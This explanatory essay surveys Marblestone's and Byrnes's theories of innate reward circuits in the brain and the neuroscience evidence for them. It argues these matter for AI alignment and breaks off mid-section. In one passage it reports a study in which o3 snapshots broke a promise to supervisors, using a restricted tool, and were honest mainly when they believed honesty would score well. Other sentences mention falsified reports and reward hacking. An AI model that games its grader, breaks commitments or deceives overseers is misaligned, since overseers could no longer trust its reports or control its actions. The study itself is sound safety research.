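# Adam Marblestone's case for neuroscience and connectomics as a route to AI alignment

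## The 2016 theory that evolution built many cost functions into the brain

Adam Marblestone, who runs the non-profit Convergent Research, argues that evolution built many reward and training signals into the brain, and that they shape what an animal learns and comes to want. He thinks that knowing how these signals produce social motives such as friendship and shame could help people design the motives of AI systems. He wants to find the signals by mapping whole mammal brains, and he promotes a type of non-profit called a focused research organization to build the maps.

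Marblestone earned a doctorate in biophysics at Harvard with the geneticist George Church, where he drew up plans for mapping whole brains. He then worked with Ed Boyden at MIT. Boyden's lab, the Synthetic Neurobiology Group, credits him with helping to start optical connectomics, the mapping of neural wiring with light microscopes. According to *Adam Marblestone*, his staff profile at Convergent Research, he worked after MIT as chief strategy officer of Kernel, a brain-computer interface company, and as a research scientist on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team, before becoming Convergent's chief executive.

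### Cost, reward and alignment

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Training changes the weights to reduce a quantity called the cost function, or loss function. For a network that labels photographs, the cost might measure how far its labels are from the right ones. The usual method, gradient descent, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the cost, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Backpropagation makes this practical in a network with many layers by starting from the error at the output and working back layer by layer to compute how much each weight contributed.

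Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from reward, without being given the right answer. A reward function scores what the agent does or experiences, and the agent adjusts itself to collect more reward, so the reward function determines what it learns to seek. Reinforcement learning is usually less efficient than learning from a full list of errors, because a single score carries much less information.

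Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, even when nobody is checking. Reward functions matter for alignment because an agent with a badly chosen one can become very good at pursuing the wrong goal.

### Three hypotheses

By 2016, machine learning had made great progress by minimizing simple cost functions in large networks, while neuroscientists mostly studied neural codes and circuits. In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016), Marblestone, Greg Wayne of Google DeepMind and Konrad Kording of Northwestern University tried to join the two fields.

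Their central hypothesis is that the brain optimizes cost functions. Neurons in an area change their properties, such as the strength of their synapses, so that the area gets better at the task its cost function defines. Taken loosely, this is nearly empty, because the laws of physics can also be described as minimizing something. The three therefore made the stronger claim that the brain can work out how much each neuron contributed to an error, even through many layers, and that it has ways of setting which cost functions its networks train on.

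The evidence was indirect. People's movements come close to the optimum for energy use and risk. Theorists had also found several ways real neurons might approximate backpropagation, which many researchers had once thought biologically implausible. In feedback alignment, for example, the error signals travel backwards through random connections, and the network still learns nearly as well on a variety of tasks as it does with exact ones. A brain could therefore learn in a similar way, and Marblestone and colleagues treated whether any brain does as the first thing to find out.

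The hypothesis that matters most for the rest of Marblestone's case is that cost functions differ between brain areas and change over development. One area might minimize errors of movement, another the surprise in what the eyes deliver, and an infant's visual system might train on simple contrasts first and on faces later. The paper puts this in words, but notation makes the contrast with a simple network easier to see. Such a network has weights $\theta$ and one cost $L$, fixed for the whole of training:

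$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta)$$

In the brain, on this hypothesis, each area $a$ has its own weights $\theta_a$, and at developmental stage $s$ they change so as to lower that area's cost for that stage:

$$\Delta\theta_a = -\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_a} L_{a,s}(\theta_a, z)$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size and $z$ is the signals that reach the area from the senses and the rest of the brain. With $A$ areas and $S$ stages, there can be as many as $A \times S$ cost functions instead of one. Because $z$ includes the output of other areas, what one area has learned can become part of the cost function that trains the next.

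The remaining hypothesis is that this optimization runs inside specialized structures that exist before learning starts. The thalamus may route information, the hippocampus may store and complete memories, and the basal ganglia help choose between actions. Marblestone and colleagues argued that a network without such built-in structures would not develop complex thought even with a rich set of cost functions, much as a programmer needs the right data structure as well as a clear goal.

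### Ducklings, faces and hands

The brain would need many cost functions because generic learning from raw sensory data isn't guaranteed to teach an animal what it needs to know, or to teach it in a useful order. Such data is plentiful and can be learned from without labels, but a generic learner picks up whatever is statistically prominent in it. Marblestone and colleagues proposed that evolution solves this problem by bootstrapping, where a crude built-in signal trains a first skill, which then supplies the signal for the next.

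The paper's simplest example is a duckling, which imprints early in life by storing a template of its parent. The genome cannot contain a picture of this particular duck, so it supplies a rule for when to store a template and of what sort of thing. The template can then generate targets, such as having the parent close by. The gap between the target and what the duckling currently sees works as a cost, and following the parent lowers it. Following also brings the duckling to where the parent feeds, where it can learn to forage.

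A face area could develop in a similar way:

1. A simple innate circuit responds to two dots above a line. This is a poor face detector, but a local rule is enough to build it.
2. The circuit's output marks the moments when a face is probably in view, and a trainable area of cortex learns to detect faces from those moments.
3. The area then learns to tell expressions apart. It draws on features that it has picked up without supervision, and on error signals from other areas that process social reward.

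In the notation above, $L_{\text{face},1}$ penalizes disagreement with the dots-and-line detector, while $L_{\text{face},2}$ depends on social signals that the area could not have used at the start.

There is decent evidence for the first step. Babies are drawn to face-like patterns from birth, and monkeys raised without seeing a face prefer faces on first exposure (Zador, 2019, *A critique of pure learning*). The later steps are more speculative. Marblestone and colleagues noted that nobody knew why face-selective areas form in much the same place in different people. A special local cost function was one possible explanation, but the areas might instead be a by-product of competition between neurons. People also develop an area for written words, which evolution cannot have specified in detail.

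A system trained by a crude detector can become better than that detector. Marblestone and colleagues supported this with a working program that Ullman, Harari and Dorfman published in 2012, which Marblestone also describes in an essay for the magazine Asterisk. The program starts with a rule that detects "mover" events, in which one object sets another in motion, and labels the likely mover as a hand. From those labels it learns what hands look like, so it can find a hand that is still. It also learns where hands sit relative to the body. Motion, appearance and body context then correct one another, and the resulting detector outperforms every rule that trained it. Once it can detect hands and faces, the program can learn the direction of gaze by assuming that people tend to look towards hands. Bootstrapping therefore works, at least in software, but psychologists were still trying to find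 out whether infants use these particular methods.

### The argument from the size of the genome

Marblestone and colleagues also suggested that a cost function may be much easier for biology to specify than the solution the brain learns from it. Calculations by Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, make this idea attractive. A human brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons and some $10^{14}$ connections. Identifying each connection's target among $10^{11}$ neurons takes $\log_2 10^{11} \approx 37$ bits, so a complete wiring list needs about $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ bits. The genome has about $3 \times 10^9$ letters, each with four possible values, so it can hold about $6 \times 10^9$ bits. The wiring list is therefore roughly 600,000 times too long to fit in the genome. But a short rule can specify a very large network. Zador gives the example of the network that plays Go best,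 which can be specified by that description and the rules of the game.

In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, a December 2025 podcast, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel argued that the genome has room for many reward functions. He said that the genome is 3 gigabytes and only a small fraction of it concerns the brain, but a reward function in Python is "literally a line", so a thousand of them take up very little space. Marblestone agreed. Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes is too high because it counts a whole byte for each letter of the genome. Each letter needs only two bits, which brings the total to about 0.75 gigabytes. *Lost in translation*, an article on the same gap between genes and brains, compares that amount to an old compact disc.

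The smaller number makes compression more necessary, but cost functions are only one way to compress. Zador instead concludes from the same arithmetic that the genome stores compact wiring rules, and that most animal behavior comes from the circuits these rules build, with clever learning playing a minor part. Spiders, for example, are born ready to hunt, and deer mice reared by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, have since used artificial networks to work out how a comparatively simple genome could produce a complex circuit with innate abilities. The two views overlap, since a built-in face detector is itself innate wiring, but they differ on how much is left to learning.

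A cost function that penalizes the sight of a spider fits in "one line" of code only if some other circuit already detects spiders. Patel pointed out that innate signals for spiders and for love would both have to plug into some innate visual system. Marblestone agreed that this was complicated, and took it as a reason to expect much of the relevant genome to go into such circuits. When asked how many bases that would take, he said he did not know.

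### Proposed tests, and a question about evolution

Marblestone and colleagues listed several ways to check whether a brain area optimizes a cost function:

- Guess the cost, optimize a simulated network for it, and compare the simulated neurons' responses with measured ones.
- Track many synapses as they change. Under gradient descent the changes should point downhill on some surface, with little rotation around it. In 2016 nobody could monitor enough synapses to try this.
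- Disturb the connections and see whether the system returns to the same optimum. This was becoming feasible in motor areas, with brain-machine interfaces.
- Find the connections that carry error signals, stimulate them so as to impose a cost of the experimenter's own choosing, and see whether the circuit learns it.

The first test is weak on its own, because a theorist who can choose any cost function for any area at any stage can always find one that a finished circuit optimizes. Imposing a cost function is a much stricter test, since the experimenter has to commit to a prediction beforehand. It also requires knowing which connections carry the training signals, and this is one reason the paper already called for large-scale brain maps.

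To show that brain areas have different cost functions, researchers would have to rule out the simpler explanation that the areas only receive different inputs. Marblestone and colleagues suggested inferring an area's cost function from how its synapses change, and looking for cell or synapse types with distinct molecules for each cost function. They also predicted that each specialized structure should learn from its own kind of failure. Memory circuits should change when the animal failed to remember something that mattered, and attention circuits when attending elsewhere would have helped.

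They also asked whether evolution separated cost functions from optimization algorithms, and favored the idea that it did. Engineers routinely make this separation when they apply deep learning to a new problem, by keeping backpropagation and writing a new cost function. A brain with the same division would be easier to improve, because a better learning algorithm would help the whole cortex at once, while a change to one area's cost function would not affect the others. Marblestone and his coauthors left open what biological form the separation takes. The six-layered cortex may be a common optimizer, with other circuits supplying the cost functions. Or some wiring rules within each circuit may specify the optimizer while others specify the cost function.

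### Buzsáki's objection

All of this assumes that terms like "cost function" refer to something real in the brain. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki, author of *The Brain from Inside Out*, doubts that borrowed terms do. According to Bernard (2020), an editorial in the journal *eNeuro*, he thinks behavioral and cognitive neuroscience should invent its own vocabulary and start from mechanisms. On the podcast Brain Inspired, Buzsáki complained that physics, chemistry and genetics each defined their own terms but neuroscience never did. In a related complaint, reported by Quanta Magazine (2025), the science historian Matthew Cobb calls the McCulloch and Pitts model, the ancestor of today's artificial networks, "complete rubbish". Poeppel and Adolfi (2020), in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, disagree with Buzsáki's remedy and oppose giving neural machinery priority in explanation.

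Marblestone raised Buzsáki's view when Patel asked whether neuroscientists have the right concepts. He thinks research should pursue both approaches. Some groups should simulate a tiny worm or a zebrafish from the bottom up, as a physical system, without using terms from AI. Others should reverse-engineer the brain in the language of learning rules and costs, which he guesses will "work-ish". This second approach has had two successes. Temporal-difference learning, an algorithm that learns from the gap between predicted and received reward, matches the behavior of some dopamine neurons. Convolutional networks, a design for image recognition, predict activity in the visual system better than other models do. These results are good reasons to keep the vocabulary, but they are weaker support for the 2016 theory, since neither requires a large set of costs that vary by area and age.

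### The missing link to alignment

AI safety is not part of the 2016 paper's argument. The closest it comes is a remark that infants seem to use early notions of goals and agency to bootstrap "heuristics for ethical evaluation". Its lessons for machine learning are about capability: learning from less data, handling many timescales, and combining specialized parts. On its own, an engineer could use this theory of how brains learn efficiently to build a more capable system without improving the system's goals.

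Marblestone and colleagues distinguished the cost functions that train particular circuits from the functions that predict an animal's total future reward. The latter bear most directly on motives, but Marblestone and colleagues said they had not emphasized them because others had studied them extensively. A brain area can learn to recognize faces well under a built-in cost function without making a person care about anyone. Alignment also requires an account of how innate rewards attach to things absent from our evolutionary past, such as a colleague's good opinion. Marblestone now takes that account from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher who divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers.

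## How innate rewards could attach to learned ideas, and why that matters for alignment

Marblestone used himself as an example of the problem when he talked to Patel. If he explains the ideas of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, badly on a podcast and then imagines LeCun listening, he will feel ashamed. Shame feels bad and changes what people do next, so it works like a negative reward, and the capacity for it is presumably innate. But the genome contains nothing about LeCun, podcasts or scientific reputation. People learn those ideas, and no gene can specify in advance which neurons will represent them. The problem is to explain how the right neurons get connected to the innate shame response.

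The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever said on an earlier episode that he knew of no good theory of how evolution encodes such high-level desires, but Marblestone thinks Byrnes has one.

### A part that learns and a part that steers

Byrnes published his theory in 2022 as an online series, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, and has revised it since. In the chapter *Two subsystems*, Byrnes (2026) divides the brain by whether a region "learns from scratch". The regions that do form the learning subsystem, which makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its output is useless at birth and improves with experience, and it comes to hold a person's model of the world.

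The steering subsystem is the rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Byrnes compares it to the "business logic" in a company's software, a collection of rules that each do a specific job. One rule might produce goosebumps in the cold. Another might start rewarding the cortex for finding food when the body is underfed.

Each subsystem needs its own sensory processing. A mouse should run from a dark shape that grows larger overhead, because the shape is often a bird. The visual cortex may not learn to represent such shapes, and if it does, the genome cannot specify which neurons will represent them. An innate escape circuit therefore needs a detector whose wiring doesn't depend on learning. For vision, the superior colliculus in the brainstem provides crude built-in detectors for motion, faces and threats.

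Byrnes credits Jeff Hawkins, who also writes on brains and AI, with pushing him towards the two-part picture. It looks a little like the discredited "triune brain" theory, in which evolution stacked newer layers on top of a reptile's brain. But Byrnes rejects that history and thinks the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems.

A more serious dispute is whether the cortex starts out blank. Byrnes, in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), lists Steven Pinker, most other evolutionary psychologists and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum among those who would probably disagree that it does. If they are right, the genome may have more direct ways to attach feelings to ideas, and shame in front of LeCun is less puzzling.

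### From a flinch to the word "spider"

To solve this puzzle, Byrnes proposes circuits that he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict one of the steering subsystem's signals from whatever the learning subsystem is representing at the time. He thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of them. One predicts how rewarding a thought will be, and others predict goosebumps, tears or the taste of salt.

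Marblestone explained the process to Patel with a spider:

1. Something small and dark moves quickly towards the body. The superior colliculus detects it, and neurons in the hypothalamus set off a flinch, which also counts as a negative reward.
2. A Thought Assessor receives the flinch signal. It adjusts its connections so that the activity reaching it shortly before, from milliseconds to seconds earlier, would have predicted the flinch.
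3. That activity comes from the learned model of the world, in which some neurons represent spiders. They tend to be active before this kind of flinch, so their connections to the assessor get stronger, while the connections of irrelevant neurons fade.
4. The word "spider" activates the same neurons. When someone hears that there is a spider on their back, the assessor predicts a flinch, although the superior colliculus has detected nothing.
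5. The steering subsystem uses the prediction in working out the reward. A mere sentence can now produce a negative reward, and the learning subsystem learns from that in turn.

In symbols, let $x_t$ be the activity of the learning subsystem at time $t$, and $s_k$ the steering signal that assessor $k$ predicts. The assessor has weights $w_k$ and computes

$$\hat{s}_k(t) = f(w_k \cdot x_t)$$

It changes $w_k$ to reduce the error $\left(s_k(t+\tau) - \hat{s}_k(t)\right)^2$, where $\tau$ is the short delay before the signal arrives. The reward is then

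$$r_t = R\left(o_t,\, b_t,\, \hat{s}_1(t), \ldots, \hat{s}_K(t)\right)$$

where $o_t$ is what the steering subsystem's own senses detect and $b_t$ is the state of the body. The genome fixes the rule $R$. The predictions depend on learned weights, so the situations that a person finds rewarding or unpleasant can multiply while the innate rule stays the same.

Patel objected that the brain never had a training example for the sentence about the spider. Marblestone replied that the assessor generalizes because its inputs are already abstract. A detector that gets its input from the superior colliculus can respond only to small dark things that move, while one that gets it from concepts can respond to anything that brings the concept to mind, including a book.

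Most talk of spiders is not followed by a spider, so an assessor that learned only from flinches at real spiders would soon stop responding to the word. Byrnes's solution is that the steering subsystem sometimes accepts the assessor's prediction as correct, which leaves no error to learn from, and at other times overrides it using its own information. The genome therefore has to supply rules for when to override a prediction, as well as rules for what to reward.

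Shame would work the same way. Marblestone supposes that the steering subsystem has some crude innate cues for friendliness and status, and that the neurons that matter for status are the ones that predict those cues. This is much vaguer than the spider example, because he doesn't say what a crude status detector would respond to.

Laughter is one of the better-developed social cases. Marblestone writes in Asterisk that Byrnes thinks circuits in the hypothalamus produce laughter when there are mild signs of danger but no serious ones, as when someone tickles a baby. An assessor that learns to predict laughter could later respond to jokes and awkward moments. Marblestone acknowledges that these accounts of social instincts "are not fully biologically or algorithmically fleshed out". The location of the assessors is also unsettled. The essay says Byrnes expects most of them to be in the extended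 striatum, while on the podcast Marblestone talked about the amygdala and the cortex.

The theory is Byrnes's, and Marblestone connects it to his own 2016 proposal, since the steering subsystem is a natural place for evolution to have put many specialized training signals. He also connects it to the small size of the genome, which would need to contain only crude cues and a way to train predictors, rather than a list of everything a person might come to care about. He wants to use brain maps to compare the steering circuits of related species that have different social instincts.

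### The argument for alignment

Byrnes studies the brain because he is worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything people's intelligence lets them do. Marblestone accepts most of Byrnes's argument, though less confidently. It goes like this:

1. Advanced AI will come to resemble the brain's design. It will be "brain-like AGI", which learns continuously by model-based reinforcement learning (learning a model of the world and planning with it) under a built-in reward function.
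2. The reward function will shape what such an AI wants.
3. The rewards needed to make an AI competent are far fewer than those needed to give it human-like social motives, so developers can succeed at the former without the latter.
4. Human brains contain a partly successful example of a reward function that makes a powerful learner care about others.
5. So researchers should find out how it works.

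Byrnes expects advanced AI to be brain-like, and LeCun has proposed a broadly similar design. Marblestone has doubts about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, but he told Patel, "I don't have a super strong claim that LLMs can't do it." His doubts come mainly from how different LLMs look from a brain. That is a reasonable hunch for a neuroscientist but a weak argument, and the rest of the case depends heavily on it.

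**Does the reward function shape motives?** Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learns to play games. If its reward were always zero, it would make random moves forever and never start pursuing a goal such as justice. Such a system needs a reward to develop goals, but the reward doesn't determine which goals it develops. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a game-playing agent whose designers rewarded it for collecting a coin. The agent instead learned to run to the right, where the coin had always been.

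Byrnes accepts that the training environment matters too. But he thinks its influence will fade in a system that keeps learning, much as adults who move away drop habits their parents taught them. That makes the reward function more important, and means designers can't make up for a bad one with a good training environment.

The best-supported step in the argument is that competence needs less innate machinery than kindness. Byrnes suggests that general intelligence needs an innate drive for curiosity, perhaps a tendency to attend to people and language, and some signals that help to set up the learning system. He points to high-functioning sociopaths, who can understand science, carry out elaborate plans, and answer questions about ethics without being moved by it. A weakness of this example is that sociopaths have some social instincts and grow up among people who have the usual ones. Marblestone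 has a better example in language models, which learned language without making eye contact with anyone.

Patel suggested that even an AI that only wanted to make paperclips would need curiosity and other drives to learn physics and build spaceships. Marblestone agreed but thought the list of such drives was short. Byrnes adds that developers will be tempted to invent rewards that no animal has, such as one for increasing a bank balance, which would work well until the AI was clever enough to hack the bank.

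**Are humans a good example?** People can be cruel, and they can fake kindness. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, a 2025 policy essay, Marblestone and Andrew Payne of the brain-mapping group E11 Bio use fake kindness to support their case. They argue that a sociopath who pretends to cooperate looks fine from the outside, so training an AI on its outward behavior may not be enough, and researchers should look at what produces real concern for others.

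Human cruelty is a harder objection to answer. Byrnes notes that the rodent hypothalamus contains cell groups for aggression as well as for parenting, and he lists status and jealousy among the human social drives. An AI with all of these drives would be worrying to build. Marblestone replies that engineers should borrow the brain's methods of teaching instead of copying the brain exactly. This helps only if they can separate the circuits behind compassion from the ones behind jealousy, and nobody knows whether they can. Marblestone also describes addiction, depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder as possible failures of the brain's internal teaching, which would mean the system can go wrong even by its own standards.

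**Would the method work on something much smarter than a person?** Marblestone concedes in Asterisk that even a perfect understanding of how the brain is steered might not carry over to a superintelligence. But he also mentions Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who has become more optimistic about alignment because a baby can control its much more capable mother through her maternal instinct. Marblestone calls the idea "wacky-sounding" but thinks it could become a research program. The large gap in ability makes the analogy encouraging, but babies and mothers evolved together, and a mother's instincts fit the cues babies give. An AI's designers would have to create that fit themselves and make it last while the AI kept learning.

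**Could researchers look inside the AI instead?** Patel suggested that interpretability research, which tries to work out what a trained network's internal activity represents, was already making progress on getting AIs to care about the right things. Marblestone replied that researchers can use it to study existing language models, but not a brain-like system that is still hypothetical.

This is partly right, but as he writes himself, engineers already use model-based reinforcement learning in games and robotics, and researchers could practice on those systems. Byrnes's stronger reply is that a brain-like AGI might have millions of learned concepts that would keep changing as it ran, and a company that paused its AI to inspect them would fall behind a competitor that didn't. He still supports interpretability as one part of a plan.

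Even if every step holds, brain research is only one way forward. Byrnes also wants AI researchers to study reward functions directly, which he thinks the field has neglected in favor of better ways to maximize them. He expects this work and brain research to help each other, because AI researchers don't yet have the theory to explain how human social instincts work.

### Does any of this apply to language models?

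Marblestone has given two different answers. In Asterisk he writes that many AI researchers think large enough language models won't need continual learning or a built-in world model. If those researchers are right, he says, Byrnes's theory has little bearing on AI safety. But Marblestone and Payne offer the brain's reward circuits as a "reference design" for AI motivation and discuss embedding social circuits in frontier models. They criticize reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to earn better ratings. In their view, it seems to leave the model's internal drives untouched.

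One could reconcile these positions by supposing that future frontier models will be more brain-like, but the policy essay presents the problem as one that today's systems already have. Byrnes is closer to the *Asterisk* position. He thinks language models and brain-like AGI are profoundly different kinds of algorithm, because language models get most of their abilities from imitating human text. He thinks this imitation makes them easier to align but also limits what they can discover.

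Evidence from 2026 complicates both positions. When Marblestone spoke to Patel in December 2025, he expected AI to get very good at proving theorems in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. He knew the subject well, since he sits on the board of Lean, one of Convergent's focused research organizations. He was less sure whether a machine would prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, saying, "Maybe, I don't know."

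Less than eleven months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

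This should make people less confident that language models are a dead end. By Marblestone's reasoning in *Asterisk*, it also makes Byrnes's theory somewhat less likely to matter for AI safety. The update shouldn't be enormous, because mathematics is where Marblestone most expected success. Lean gives a nearly perfect training signal, since a proof either checks or doesn't. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge also described guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end.

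Byrnes's very different test is whether an AI with no human help could found a company and grow it over several years to $1 billion in annual revenue. In early 2026 he thought language models fell "comically short" of that. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (March 2026), he argues that imitation cannot teach a system to keep learning as people do, but warns readers not to conclude that language models can't scale to superintelligence. When a commenter suggested ways to add continual learning to language models, Byrnes said a working method "might or might not exist".

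The other evidence comes from Højmark and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research, who asked whether reinforcement learning teaches a language model to please its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. This is hard to test because a model motivated to score well will usually act like one motivated to do the job properly. So the team changed what the models believed about the grader.

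Researchers took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each snapshot, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but later turned out to need that tool to finish its task.

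| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents. The documents changed how honest it was about this, and it was honest mostly when it believed that honesty would score well. The team's blog post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describes a similar result in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports. The team also tried the method on models it had deliberately trained to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks the method correctly identified which group each model was trained to please. The rates may not hold for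 released models, which do get safety training, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than others.

These results suggest that Marblestone conceded too much in *Asterisk*. How rewards turn into motives already matters for language models, and it matters more as developers use more reinforcement learning. Similarly, Byrnes thinks his own argument that AI will become ruthless applies imperfectly to today's language models and applied even less to earlier ones.

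The results also count against part of the policy essay. Marblestone and Payne worried that training on outward behavior leaves a model's drives untouched, but in this experiment the training seems to have changed the model's goals for the worse. A more humane reward function inspired by the brain might not fix that, because a model that has learned to seek high scores from graders could treat it as another grader.

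Byrnes's theory contains one idea that might help, which is that reward depends on what the learner is thinking, through the Thought Assessors, as well as on what it does. The nearest equivalent in a language model would be a set of circuits that read its internal activity and feed into its reward. Marblestone and Payne don't propose a design for such circuits, and an obvious risk is that the model would learn to think in ways the circuits don't detect. A brain can keep correcting its assessors against real flinches, tastes and pains, but a language model has no body to supply such signals, so its designers would have to find another signal that the model couldn't fake.

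## What animal studies and brain-trained models show

In Asterisk, Marblestone writes that neuroscience supports Byrnes's theory, although its details are "far from validated". His evidence comes from counts of cell types in the mouse brain and from experiments on mice, songbirds and flies. These studies address different parts of the theory, and none follows the whole chain from an innate cue, through a learned idea, to a reward.

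### Where the mouse brain keeps its cell types

If evolution encoded many specific rules in the steering subsystem but only a general learning method in the cortex, the steering subsystem should have more kinds of parts than the cortex. Marblestone's main evidence for this is a 2023 atlas, *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, by Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues, including Fei Chen and Evan Macosko of the Broad Institute.

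The team took tissue from 92 places in the brains of 55 mice and read the RNA in 4,388,420 cell nuclei. RNA shows which genes a cell is using. A program grouped similar nuclei and kept splitting the groups as long as at least three marker genes distinguished the resulting groups. This produced 4,998 groups, 97% of them neurons. The team estimated that it had found about 90% of all the types.

To see where the types were, the researchers measured gene expression in thin slices through one hemisphere of another mouse and matched 1,937 of them to locations. They then counted how many types it took to account for 95% of the mapped spots in each small region. By this measure, the midbrain was the most diverse of the brain's 12 main regions, followed by the hypothalamus, pons and medulla. All four belong to what Byrnes calls the steering subsystem.

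Most of the brain's neurons are elsewhere, in the cortex and cerebellum. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, plotted neuron numbers against cell-type numbers for each region, and proposed that the two subsystems grow in different ways. If a region has $N$ neurons and $T$ types, the relationship is

$$T \propto N^{\alpha}$$

with $\alpha$ below 1 in the learning subsystem and above 1 in the steering subsystem. To take made-up values, if $\alpha$ is 0.5, a region with 100 times as many neurons has only 10 times as many types. If $\alpha$ is 1.5, it has 1,000 times as many. The cortex grows by copying the same parts, while the brainstem and hypothalamus grow by adding new ones. Many neuroscientists had expected the cortex to be the complicated part, and one estimate had put its cell types as high as 1,000.

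The broad pattern looks reliable. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023) and *Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) also mapped the whole mouse brain, and Chen and Macosko report that the atlases agree on where the diversity is. The exact counts are less certain because they depend on where the program stops splitting. A rule based on distinct markers also tends to miss gradual differences from one area of cortex to the next.

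### Why a reward might need its own cells

This evidence puzzled Patel, who asked why each reward function would need a different cell type. Marblestone answered that genes have to wire up an innate circuit because learning cannot. Nearly all of an animal's cells carry the same genome, so two neurons can get different genetic instructions only by using different genes. Suppose a circuit has to connect neurons that detect small, skittering things to neurons that cause a flinch. The two groups could make matching proteins that cause them to form a synapse when they meet. An RNA atlas would then count them as two cell types. The cortex can work with fewer types because learning adjusts its connections later.

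Patrick Mineault, a computational neuroscientist, sympathized with Patel. In an essay excerpted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Cell types*, he says he used to think of cell types as an "implementation detail", but changed his mind after talking to Marblestone, Byrnes, Zador and others. He cites a point from Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, that all primary rewards are internal. A steak is rewarding only because circuits in the brain make fat, salt and warmth feel good. The genome has to build those circuits, and things like money later get their value from them.

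Labelling cells this way doesn't require many genes. Langlieb and colleagues found that a median of three genes was enough to identify a cell type, and that the most useful genes were often those for neuropeptides, which neurons use to signal to each other. In principle, 20 genes that are each on or off could label more than a million types.

This is a good answer to Patel, although Marblestone said evolution might have found other wiring rules. But the answer applies to every innate circuit, including those unrelated to reward.

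### Rewards or reflexes?

A type of neuron that helps a mouse swallow adds as much to the count of cell types as one that makes company rewarding. Chen and Macosko use swallowing as an example of how complicated the steering subsystem has to be. A circuit in the medulla coordinates dozens of muscles in sequence while monitoring the animal's breathing so that food doesn't enter the airway. They say there are hundreds of such behaviors. The brainstem would therefore need many cell types even if it never sent a training signal to the cortex.

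The hypothalamus has a similar mixture of jobs. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about a book on the hypothalamus, describes a hypothetical rule that, when an animal is starving, lowers its sex drive, raises its tolerance for pain, makes it feel hungry and makes eating more rewarding. Only the last effect explicitly changes a reward. The cell counts fit Byrnes's theory, but they also fit the possibility that the brainstem and hypothalamus mostly run the body.

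Stimulation experiments are more direct evidence about motives. Chen and Macosko cite studies in which activating particular groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, itch, nausea or a state like social isolation. In people, electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus has brought on despair, extreme generosity and shame. Shame was Marblestone's example of a feeling that has to attach to learned ideas. But the human evidence comes from unusual cases, and an electrode can affect many kinds of cells at once. It suggests that activating these regions can produce shame, but it doesn't explain how the thought of Yann LeCun would activate them.

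Chen and Macosko's paper isn't an independent test of the theory. They credit Byrnes with inspiring their division into subsystems, thank Marblestone for helpful conversations, and use the division to explain data they already had. Interpreting the 2023 measurements as a "reward function" depends on Byrnes being right, though the measurements themselves don't. A proper test would be to predict which of the unusual cell types send training signals to the learning subsystem, and then check.

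Kaplan, Logeman and colleagues (2025) found in *Sensory input, sex and function shape hypothalamic cell type development* that what a young mouse senses affects how some of its hypothalamic cell types develop. The genome therefore doesn't entirely fix these cells, and copying an innate reward function may also require copying some of the conditions in which it develops.

### Loneliness in mice

The best evidence for an innate social drive comes from Catherine Dulac's lab at Harvard. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated adult female mice from their sisters for up to five days, then reunited them. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more time it spent with its sister, and an hour together was enough to satisfy the need built up over five days. This resembles hunger, which grows without food and fades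 during a meal.

The researchers watched individual neurons in a part of the hypothalamus called the medial preoptic nucleus. One group was active while the mouse was alone and went quiet as soon as it had company. A separate group did the reverse. Neither responded in the same way to food, a pup or being held up by the tail.

They then used light to control the isolation neurons:

- When they switched the neurons on in mice that already had company, the mice sought more contact.
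- Mice avoided a chamber where the light activated these neurons, so the activity seems to be unpleasant.
- When they switched the neurons off in isolated mice, the mice were less eager for company afterwards.

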